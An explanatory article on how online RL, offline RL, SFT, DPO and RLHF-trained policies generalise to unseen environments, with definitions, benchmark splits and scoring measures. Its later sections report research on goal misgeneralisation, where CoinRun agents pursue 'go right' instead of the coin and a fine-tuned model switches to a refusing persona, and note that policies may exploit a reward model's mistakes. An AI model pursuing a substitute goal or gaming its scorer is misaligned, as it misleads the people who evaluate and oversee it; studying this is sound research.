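# Generalisation of online, offline and preference-based training to unseen environments

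## What are online, offline and preference-based training, and what is an unseen environment?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In online RL, the policy learns by trial and error, acting and collecting rewards during training. In offline training, it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, either by imitating that behaviour or by using the rewards recorded with it. Preference-based training, which language models made prominent, uses judgements about which of two answers is better.

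The regimes differ a good deal in cost and risk. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that collecting fresh experience is expensive with robots and dangerous in driving or medicine. With a large language model, generating fresh samples takes computing time. But a trained policy is rarely used in exactly the environment it was trained in. A household robot enters a new kitchen, and a chatbot receives a new question. If regimes that collect less fresh data produce policies that do worse in new environments, this offsets part of the saving. Otherwise, much online training is an unnecessary expense.

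### Environments and contexts

The standard formal model in RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

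A single MDP describes only one environment, so it cannot represent a new one. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) added a hidden parameter, the context, which stays constant during an interaction and affects both dynamics and rewards. Its example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. The site cannot change these characteristics, but they affect what happens next.

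Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this into a general account of training and testing. In their version a context $c$ fixes the distribution of starting states, the transitions, the rewards and what the policy can observe. Only the set of actions is common to all contexts. The context may change between rollouts but never within one. Fix $c$, and what remains is an ordinary MDP, which is to say one environment. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, $c$ is the seed number from which the program builds a level. For a set of contexts $C$, the expected performance of a policy is

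$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c\mid c\in C)}\big[V(\pi,c)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of contexts and $V(\pi,c)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in the environment that $c$ picks out. Training uses contexts from a set $C_{\text{train}}$ and testing uses a set $C_{\text{test}}$. An unseen environment is one whose context lies outside $C_{\text{train}}$. The value $J_{C_{\text{test}}}(\pi)$ is the test score, and $J_{C_{\text{train}}}(\pi)-J_{C_{\text{test}}}(\pi)$ is the generalisation gap.

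This definition does not guarantee that the contexts have anything in common. Kirk and colleagues observe that one could design collections in which good performance on new contexts is impossible without prior knowledge of them. So a claim that one training method "generalises better" than another is incomplete without specifying a collection of environments and a split.

The policy may or may not be able to observe the context. Hallak and colleagues meant a hidden context. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, follows that usage and contrasts it with the contextual bandit, where the policy observes the context and its action doesn't affect which context comes next. Kirk and colleagues allow both hidden and visible contexts. In their medical example, the patient is the context, and the medical history reveals some of it.

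### A prompt is a context

Chatbots fit this scheme closely. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) applies it to a model that summarises news articles. The article is the context. The state is the summary written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward is zero until the summary ends, when a second model scores whether the article supports it.

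Other works define states and actions slightly differently. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes the prompt in the state, which makes no practical difference because Kirk and colleagues also build their full state by pairing an underlying state with its context. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, treats the whole answer as a single action in a bandit environment, where the model receives a random customer prompt, responds and gets a reward, and then the episode ends.

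Unlike a game, a request for a poem has no built-in score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as an MDP with its reward function missing, so developers have to learn one from data. For a chatbot, an environment is a prompt together with a way of scoring answers. The same prompt is a different environment if the scorer rewards brevity instead of factual support. The standard for scoring answers may not be clear from the prompt. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, had to infer what a customer wanted from the text of the request, and the paper acknowledges that they could be wrong.

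In plain text generation, all the randomness comes from the policy, since appending a token has only one possible outcome. When a language model operates a shop's website or directs a robot, the result of each action also depends on the site or the room and can be random. A new environment can therefore differ in its transitions as well as in the wording of the task.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

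The simplest regime is imitation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ of prompts $x$ with model answers $y$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The sum inside the brackets is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of the whole answer. If the text so far is replaced by the state of a game and the next token by a recorded move, the same loss gives behavioural cloning, the usual name for imitation in games and robotics. InstructGPT's dataset held about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations by labellers. The loss contains no reward, so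 a careless demonstration counts as much as a good one unless somebody removes it beforehand.

Offline RL also uses a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$, but each entry is a transition $(s,a,r,s')$: a state, the action taken, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state. The policy that produced these records, the behaviour policy, may be unknown. Many offline algorithms learn action values. The value $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and it satisfies

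$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\big],$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Training adjusts an estimate of $Q$ until the two sides roughly agree on the recorded transitions, and the policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose half the recorded drivers turned left at a junction and got home, while the other half turned right and got stuck. Behavioural cloning reproduces the even mixture. Offline RL can learn to turn left.

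The maximum over $a'$ causes the difficulty because it includes actions that nobody took in the data, and the estimates for these are guesses. An online agent can try the action and correct the estimate. With a fixed dataset, an overestimate remains and spreads to the states that lead up to it, so many offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about unrecorded actions. How much this matters depends on coverage, which is how fully the dataset contains the situations and actions that a good policy would meet or take.

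### Reward models and online RL

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from an SFT policy and proceeds in two further steps. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model $r_\psi(x,y)$, a separate network with parameters $\psi$ that gives any answer a number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference into a probability. Fitting this to a preference dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ means minimising

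$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\psi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w)-r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other.

In the second step the policy writes new answers to prompts from a set $\mathcal{D}_x$, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\psi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

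The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

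Two algorithms do most of this work. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better things turned out than expected. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

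where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older copy of the policy that wrote the answer. The clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for a small number $\varepsilon$, so that one batch of answers gives no incentive to move the policy far. To know what to expect, PPO trains an additional network, the value model, often as large as the policy itself.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and sets the advantage of answer $i$, for all its tokens, to

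$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With four answers and rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, each one equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Groups are often larger than this, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

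The algorithms also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds an estimate of it to the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the PPO version penalises the divergence accumulated over the whole answer and may therefore keep answers short. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the penalty and uses a rule-based verifier for rewards instead of a learned model. With a verifier there is no learned scorer to drift away from, but the KL term also helped preserve variety.

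### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the equation can run backwards, and then it expresses the reward through the policy:

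$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^{*}$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy, which is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big].$$

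Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is positive for an answer that training has made more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative for one that has become less likely. DPO uses no separate reward model and does no sampling during training. Other offline preference objectives include KTO, which uses good-or-bad labels on single answers, and ORPO, which does not use a reference policy.

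DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, and the two would produce the same policy given perfect optimisation and data that cover every answer of interest. But DPO's loss compares only the answers in the dataset. Its effect on all other answers depends on how the network extrapolates, and for a new prompt, no answer is in the dataset.

DPO can also be trained online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Training is offline when $s=\infty$, because all answers come from the initial model, and fully online when $s=1$, because the latest policy generates every batch. Values in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, give semi-online training, which uses answers from a fairly recent policy and still lets many machines generate them in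 parallel.

### One preference pair, three uses

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. The preferred answer $y_w$ explains the scattering of sunlight, and the rejected answer $y_l$ says that the sky reflects the sea. The reference policy gives them log-probabilities of −20 and −18, so the wrong answer starts out about seven times as likely. Partway through training, the current policy gives them −18 and −19. The log-ratio of the current policy to the reference policy is then +2 for $y_w$ and −1 for $y_l$.

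SFT uses only $y_w$, the good explanation. Its loss on this example is 18, down from 20 at the start, and each update raises the probability of $y_w$. The wrong answer's probability falls only to the extent that probability shifts to other responses.

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the good and bad answers, here 2 and −1. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin inside the sigmoid is $0.1\times(2-(-1))=0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.57$, the loss is $-\log 0.57\approx0.55$, down from 0.69 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero. The update is larger when the policy orders the pair worse. Its weight is $\sigma(-0.3)\approx0.43$ here and would be about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that are already well ordered have little effect on training. Because only the difference matters, log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, even though the policy would then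 have made the *good* answer less likely than before and shifted the lost probability to answers outside the pair.

RLHF uses the pair only to fit the reward model. If that model scores the answers at 1.3 and 1.0, the difference is again 0.3 and the loss again 0.55. The policy then writes its own answer, which no annotator has read, perhaps one that mentions scattering but attributes it to dust. Suppose the reward model gives this answer 0.8 and its log-ratio is +2. After the KL penalty the reward is $0.8-0.1\times2=0.6$, and PPO or GRPO makes the answer more or less likely depending on whether 0.6 is above or below the expected reward.

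Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same preference data in this way and noted that the reward model can also score prompts for which no preferences exist. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train its reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for PPO. RLHF can therefore train the policy in more environments than the annotators covered, but the feedback in those additional environments is only as good as the reward model's predictions.

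### Three distinctions

The names of these methods run together three things that can vary separately.

Training is *online* if it collects new data and *offline* if it doesn't. Data are *on-policy* if the current version of the policy produced them and *off-policy* otherwise. Online training can be off-policy. Levine and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a buffer stores the experience of all earlier versions of a policy and the current version trains on all of it. Offline training can also begin with on-policy data. For example, a DPO dataset may consist of answers from the SFT model that training starts from. Such data are on-policy at the first update and become off-policy as the policy changes. PPO is slightly off-policy whenever it makes several updates on one batch, and the ratio $\rho_t$ is used to correct for this.

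*Reward or preference* refers to the learning signal, which the choice of algorithm does not determine. Lanchantin and colleagues build DPO pairs from rewards. For mathematics, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and for open-ended requests, they pair the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. PPO in RLHF does the reverse, training on a numerical score derived from preferences.

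| Method | New data during training? | Source of the actions or answers | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, behavioural cloning | No | Demonstrators | The example itself |
| Offline RL | No | A behaviour policy, perhaps unknown | Recorded rewards |
| DPO | No | The SFT policy or other models | Preference pairs |
| Semi-online DPO | Every $s$ updates | A recent copy of the policy | Pairs built from scores of new answers |
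| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Yes | The current policy, or a copy a few updates old | Reward-model score |
| GRPO with a verifier | Yes | The current policy, or a copy a few updates old | Rule-based check |

*DeepSeekMath* describes the methods in a common form, in which each changes the log-probability of tokens in some set of answers, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, in DPO it depends on how the policy orders the pair, and in GRPO it follows the advantage. A comparison between DPO and PPO may therefore change the source of the answers, the signal and the coefficient at once, and a difference in test scores does not show which of them was responsible. The term "offline RL" is also used inconsistently. Ivison and colleagues apply it to DPO, while Levine and colleagues reserve it for learning from recorded transitions with rewards. The narrower sense is more useful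 for comparing methods.

Standard RLHF is partly online and partly offline. The policy trains on answers it has just generated, but the reward model that scores them usually learns from preference data collected beforehand. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT covered answers from supervised policies, with only some from PPO policies, although the paper notes that developers can keep repeating the cycle with new comparisons. *DeepSeekMath* tested such a cycle, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data. Without this retraining, an "online" policy in an unfamiliar environment depends on a reward model that was trained offline and must also generalise to that environment.

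## How are training and test environments split, and what do the scores measure?

Researchers split environments by a rule that assigns some to training and keeps others for testing. This rule determines how unfamiliar the test environments are. A test environment can be as similar as another random level of the same game or as different as a new website with different commands. A training regime that works well on new levels of a game may work badly on a new website.

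### From a new level to a new interface

The mildest splits draw training and test levels from the same random generator. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game CoinRun to study this case. A character starts at the left of a level, must pass fixed and moving obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. The researchers trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels. With 100 training levels, the smaller of two networks scored 99.5 out of 100 in training and 66.8 on new levels. With 16,000, it scored 89.2 in training and 87.6 on new levels.

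*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen, which include CoinRun. An agent trains on 500 levels of a game at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, and is tested on levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a further experiment, agents met the training levels in a fixed order and moved on whenever they finished one. They became competent at the first several levels but did very badly when the levels came in random order, so they had evidently learned almost nothing about the game in general.

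Kirk and colleagues stress that the seed numbers used by random generators don't correspond to particular features of a level. A new level may therefore differ from the training levels in layout, appearance and number of enemies all at once. Experimenters can vary how many levels the agent trains on, but they can't easily tell which kind of change made it fail.

A new instruction on the same site is a somewhat larger change. WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million products, where the policy reads a description of an item and must find and buy it. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) trains on 398 of these instructions and tests on 500 others. The site works the same way in testing, but a different purchase earns the reward. The policy can still succeed because the instruction tells it what to buy. *Paying Less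 Generalization Tax* (2026) uses a version of WebShop with only 1,000 products, reserves the first 500 goals for evaluation and trains on the rest. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, although both come from "unseen WebShop instructions".

Tasks can also become harder while the environment stays the same. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a block-stacking agent has to handle more blocks than it ever did in training. For chatbots, the usual change is a new text domain. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO under such a change. If developers train a summariser on forum posts and test it on news reports, for example, the subject, the style and perhaps the standard for a good summary all change together.

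In a split with changed rules, familiar actions have new effects, as when a robot meets a more slippery floor. Researchers had studied such changes less than others when Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 collections of environments in 2021. Starting states varied in 42 collections and transition rules in 19, but only one varied the transition rules alone. Changed rules can also make a test unsolvable. If a game swaps its left and right buttons without any visible sign, a policy that starts well under the old rules must start badly under the new ones, so its failure is not evidence about how it was trained. A fair test needs either a visible clue or enough time within the rollout for the policy to discover the change.

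The largest change between training and test environments covered here is a new interface. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five environments, including WebShop, a search task and a simulated household, and tests agents in environments other than the one they trained in. The environments require different background knowledge and accept different commands, so a command that worked in the shop may have no effect in the household. The set of actions stays the same across environments only because a language model writes every command as text.

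### Interpolation and extrapolation

This order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because much depends on how widely the training environments vary. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which, during training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is *interpolation*, because training covers that combination. A test with both at 0.8 is *combinatorial interpolation*, because training covers each value but never the two together. A test with friction 0.2 is *extrapolation*, because that value is outside the training range.

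They expect interpolation along an ordered quantity, such as friction, to be the easiest. New combinations of familiar unordered features, such as colour schemes, come next, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and finally entirely new values of unordered features. Training on more environments, or on a wider range of values, makes all of these easier, even if the test value lies outside that range. For example, an agent that has practised with two, three and four blocks is better prepared for six than one that has practised only with three. For the harder cases, they see no reason to expect standard RL to generalise correctly without some built-in assumption or prior knowledge.

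Prompts are difficult to place on this scale. A medical question of ordinary length about an unfamiliar disease, for example, is interpolation in length but extrapolation in topic. A language model has also usually read text from the test domain during pretraining, so "unseen" can only mean unseen in the stage of training under comparison. This prior knowledge is one reason a language model might handle a shift that a game agent trained from scratch would not.

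### Why a validation set is needed

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and when to stop. Memorisation raises scores in the training environments, so those scores are a poor guide for choosing settings. In the CoinRun work, Cobbe and colleagues warn that settings chosen for faster training are less likely to improve generalisation.

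Choosing settings by test score inflates the reported score. If 20 settings each have a true test score of 50, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 20 will measure about 55.6 on average. This bias favours whichever method had more settings tried. Researchers therefore need a third set of environments for choosing settings. Mediratta and colleagues use 200 Procgen levels for training, 50 for choosing settings and models, and 100 for the test. For WebShop, they set aside 54 instructions for validation.

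Measuring a policy's score on validation levels requires rollouts, which offline training is supposed to avoid, so an offline method tuned on those scores has used some online interaction. If the validation environments resemble the training levels but the test uses a new domain, the chosen settings may not suit that domain. If they come from the test domain, the developers have used knowledge that they might not have before deployment.

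### Four measures

Write $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ for the average scores of a policy $\pi$ in training and test environments, and $\pi_0$ for the model before the training under study. To the test score and the generalisation gap, $G(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$, one can add two more measures:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{relative drop:}\quad & D(\pi)=G(\pi)/J_{\text{train}}(\pi),\\
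\text{gain over the untrained model:}\quad & \Delta(\pi)=J_{\text{test}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi_0).
\end{aligned}$$

The following table uses invented numbers for two policies trained from the same starting model and tested on a set harder than the training set.

| | Training score | Test score | Gap | Relative drop | Gain in test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% | 0 |
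| Policy A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 22% | +40 |
| Policy B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% | +20 |

Policy A scores 20 points higher than Policy B on the test, so it is the better choice for completing tasks in new environments. But B would appear to generalise better in a paper that reported only the gap between training and test scores, because its gap is smaller.

The untrained model already has a gap of 10. Nobody has trained it on either set, so it can't have overfitted to the training environments, and the gap exists because the test tasks are harder. A more informative quantity is the change in the gap,

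$$G(\pi)-G(\pi_0)=\big[J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{train}}(\pi_0)\big]-\Delta(\pi).$$

B improved by 20 points in both training and new environments, so the difference between its two gains is zero. A gained 50 points in training environments and 40 in new ones, a difference of 10. Some of what A learned is useful only in the training environments, but A still improved twice as much as B in new ones.

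Such opposite rankings also occur in real data. In CoinRun, the larger network trained on 2,000 levels scored 97.8 in training and 90.9 on new levels, a gap of 6.9. The smaller network trained on 12,000 levels scored 89.1 and 86.4, a gap of 2.7, but its test score was 4.5 points lower. Very weak policies can have the smallest gaps. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and Cobbe and colleagues attribute a small gap in some Procgen games to poor scores in both training and testing.

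Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap. Benchmarks often differ from the task a developer cares about, and a policy with a small gap may be the safer choice there because its performance should stay closer to what the developer saw in training. This is reasonable if a small gap on the benchmark predicts a small gap on the real task, which someone would have to check. They recommend relying mainly on the test score and using the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between methods with nearly equal test scores.

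Another weakness of the relative drop is that it depends on where the scale starts. A fall from 10 to 8 is a drop of 20%. If a policy that does nothing useful scores 5, subtracting that baseline turns the same fall into one from 5 to 3, or 40%. Papers usually report Procgen results as normalised returns, $(R-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$, so a relative drop computed from them can differ from one computed from the raw scores. Neither the gap nor the relative drop means much if the training and test scores come from different kinds of scorer.

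For policies with the same starting model, the gain gives the same ranking as the test score, because it subtracts the same number from each. The gain also shows whether training helped at all. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, lowered the WebShop score of 7-billion-parameter models from 28.59 to 10.25. Without the starting score, a reader might mistake 10.25 for modest success in an unfamiliar environment.

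### When a policy learns the wrong goal

All four measures record only how much reward a policy earns, so they can hide how it behaves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels whose layouts and obstacles varied, but with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

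Training had not distinguished "collect the coin" from "go right", since both earned the full reward in every level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the policy keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

In the original CoinRun benchmark, the coin is at the far right in the test levels as well. An agent could therefore score 98 on the standard test split, as the larger network did with unlimited training levels, without having learned to seek the coin. The gap between its training and test scores would also be close to zero. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, and the agents in the experiment had already trained on 100,000. However, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made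 the agents go for it far more often at test.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right, so the experimenters tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 rollouts in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. However, the agent's value model, which predicts reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and value networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

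*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition under which training can produce a policy that pursues a substitute goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does substantially worse than it could on the true one. If a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may therefore stop at the wrong policy. With 1% distinguishing levels, the wrong policy can score within 0.01 of the optimum. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether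 it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and the CoinRun agents improved a good deal with only 2% distinguishing levels.

The causes of a low test score can include a policy losing its skill and a policy having the wrong goal. A split should let researchers tell these apart by including test environments where the two kinds of policy behave visibly differently. Researchers then have to record the behaviour as well as the reward.

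Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in random mazes, and gave some of them a second stage of training on a different object. Each test maze contained two objects. They ran 100 rollouts for each of 276 pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Reaching an object shows that the agent can still navigate, and the choice of object is evidence about its goal. Reaching neither object is harder to interpret, because the agent might navigate well but recognise nothing worth reaching. A control run with the original training object in similar mazes would help to show whether the agent can still navigate.

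A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so the choices were far from random. Shape tended to matter more than colour. In a similar maze test by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more: an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Experimenters therefore can't safely assume they know which feature a policy has learned to follow.

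Language models can fail in a comparable way. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, used the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, in equal proportion. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. They then applied RL with a reward for correct answers to questions under label A only. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A and fell from 0.40 to zero under B.

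Someone who had only the scores for B might conclude that RL had destroyed the model's knowledge. But the questions were identical, and the model was answering them under the other label. What had changed was the choice of character. If $w_i$ is the probability that the model acts as character $i$, and $r_i$ is that character's average reward in training, a simple model of policy-gradient training changes the logit $\eta_i$ behind $w_i$ at the rate

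$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j w_j r_j.$$

Characters that score above average in training become more likely, and how they behave under any other label doesn't affect the update. The experimenters deliberately built this failure into the model, and they say that natural failures may not closely resemble it. The experiment still shows that a test score of zero need not mean the model has lost an ability, because the same questions were used in training and testing.

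### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between training regimes should give each the same amount of data, but there are several ways to count it. On Procgen's easy setting, an online agent normally takes 25 million steps in 200 levels. The expert dataset that Mediratta and colleagues built for offline methods holds only 1 million transitions, but they come from a fully trained PPO agent. The offline learner therefore gets fewer but better examples, and the count leaves out the experience used to train the expert. At a minimum, both regimes should train on the same environments, because the number of different levels strongly affects generalisation. For language models, this means using the same prompts. If RLHF also trains on unlabelled prompts, a better test score may simply come from the wider range of training prompts.

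A fair comparison also requires equal compute. In the WebShop runs of *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, each GRPO step uses 16 tasks with 8 rollouts per task and up to 15 actions per rollout, so one training step can generate up to 1,920 actions. An offline method on the same tasks generates none during training. If both run for the same number of updates, online RL uses far more compute, and the comparison doesn't show how well the offline method would do with the same amount, perhaps by using a larger dataset or model. For this reason, comparisons on reasoning tasks sometimes match the number of rollouts.

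The policies should also start from the same model. A stronger starting model raises the test score regardless of later training. Reporting the gain over the starting score only partly corrects for this, because a model that already scores 90 has little room to improve. Earlier training can also influence what a policy learns later. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. Two policies with identical final stages may therefore behave differently in new environments if their earlier training differed.

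Unequal tuning can reverse the result of a comparison between methods. Cobbe and colleagues ran Rainbow, an online method that learns action values from stored experience, on Procgen. With the default settings, the agents struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour. Using eight parallel workers and averaging their updates improved performance greatly. PPO was still more consistent across the suite, but Rainbow did significantly better in several games. The same risk arises whenever researchers tune a new method carefully but take the baseline's settings from an older paper.

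Finally, the score has to reveal when a policy has failed to adapt to the new environment. If CoinRun's score had counted how often an agent reached the end of the level, the agents that ignored the coin would have received nearly full marks. Similarly, a reward model trained on forum summaries may still reward their style when it scores summaries of news articles, making a policy that has failed to adapt appear to have transferred perfectly. Using the training reward model as the judge also favours online RL, because PPO and GRPO have optimised against that model and may have learned to exploit its mistakes. An independent judge avoids this bias, provided it can recognise a good answer in the new domain.

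## Do offline methods do worse than online RL on new game levels?

Offline methods did worse than online RL in the first benchmark built to test this. Mediratta and colleagues trained six offline methods on recordings of PPO agents playing the 16 Procgen games. On average, all six scored lower than PPO on new levels, but they also scored lower on the training levels. Their lower scores on new levels could therefore come from learning the training levels less well, from carrying less of that skill over to other levels, or both.

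### Six ways to learn from a PPO agent

The datasets for each game come from a PPO agent's play on the 200 levels it had trained on. The *expert* dataset contains 1 million transitions from the finished agent, and a larger version contains 10 million. The *mixed* dataset also contains 1 million transitions, half from the finished agent and half from an earlier version that scored about 50% as much. A third dataset contains all 25 million transitions from the agent's own training run, including its poor early play.

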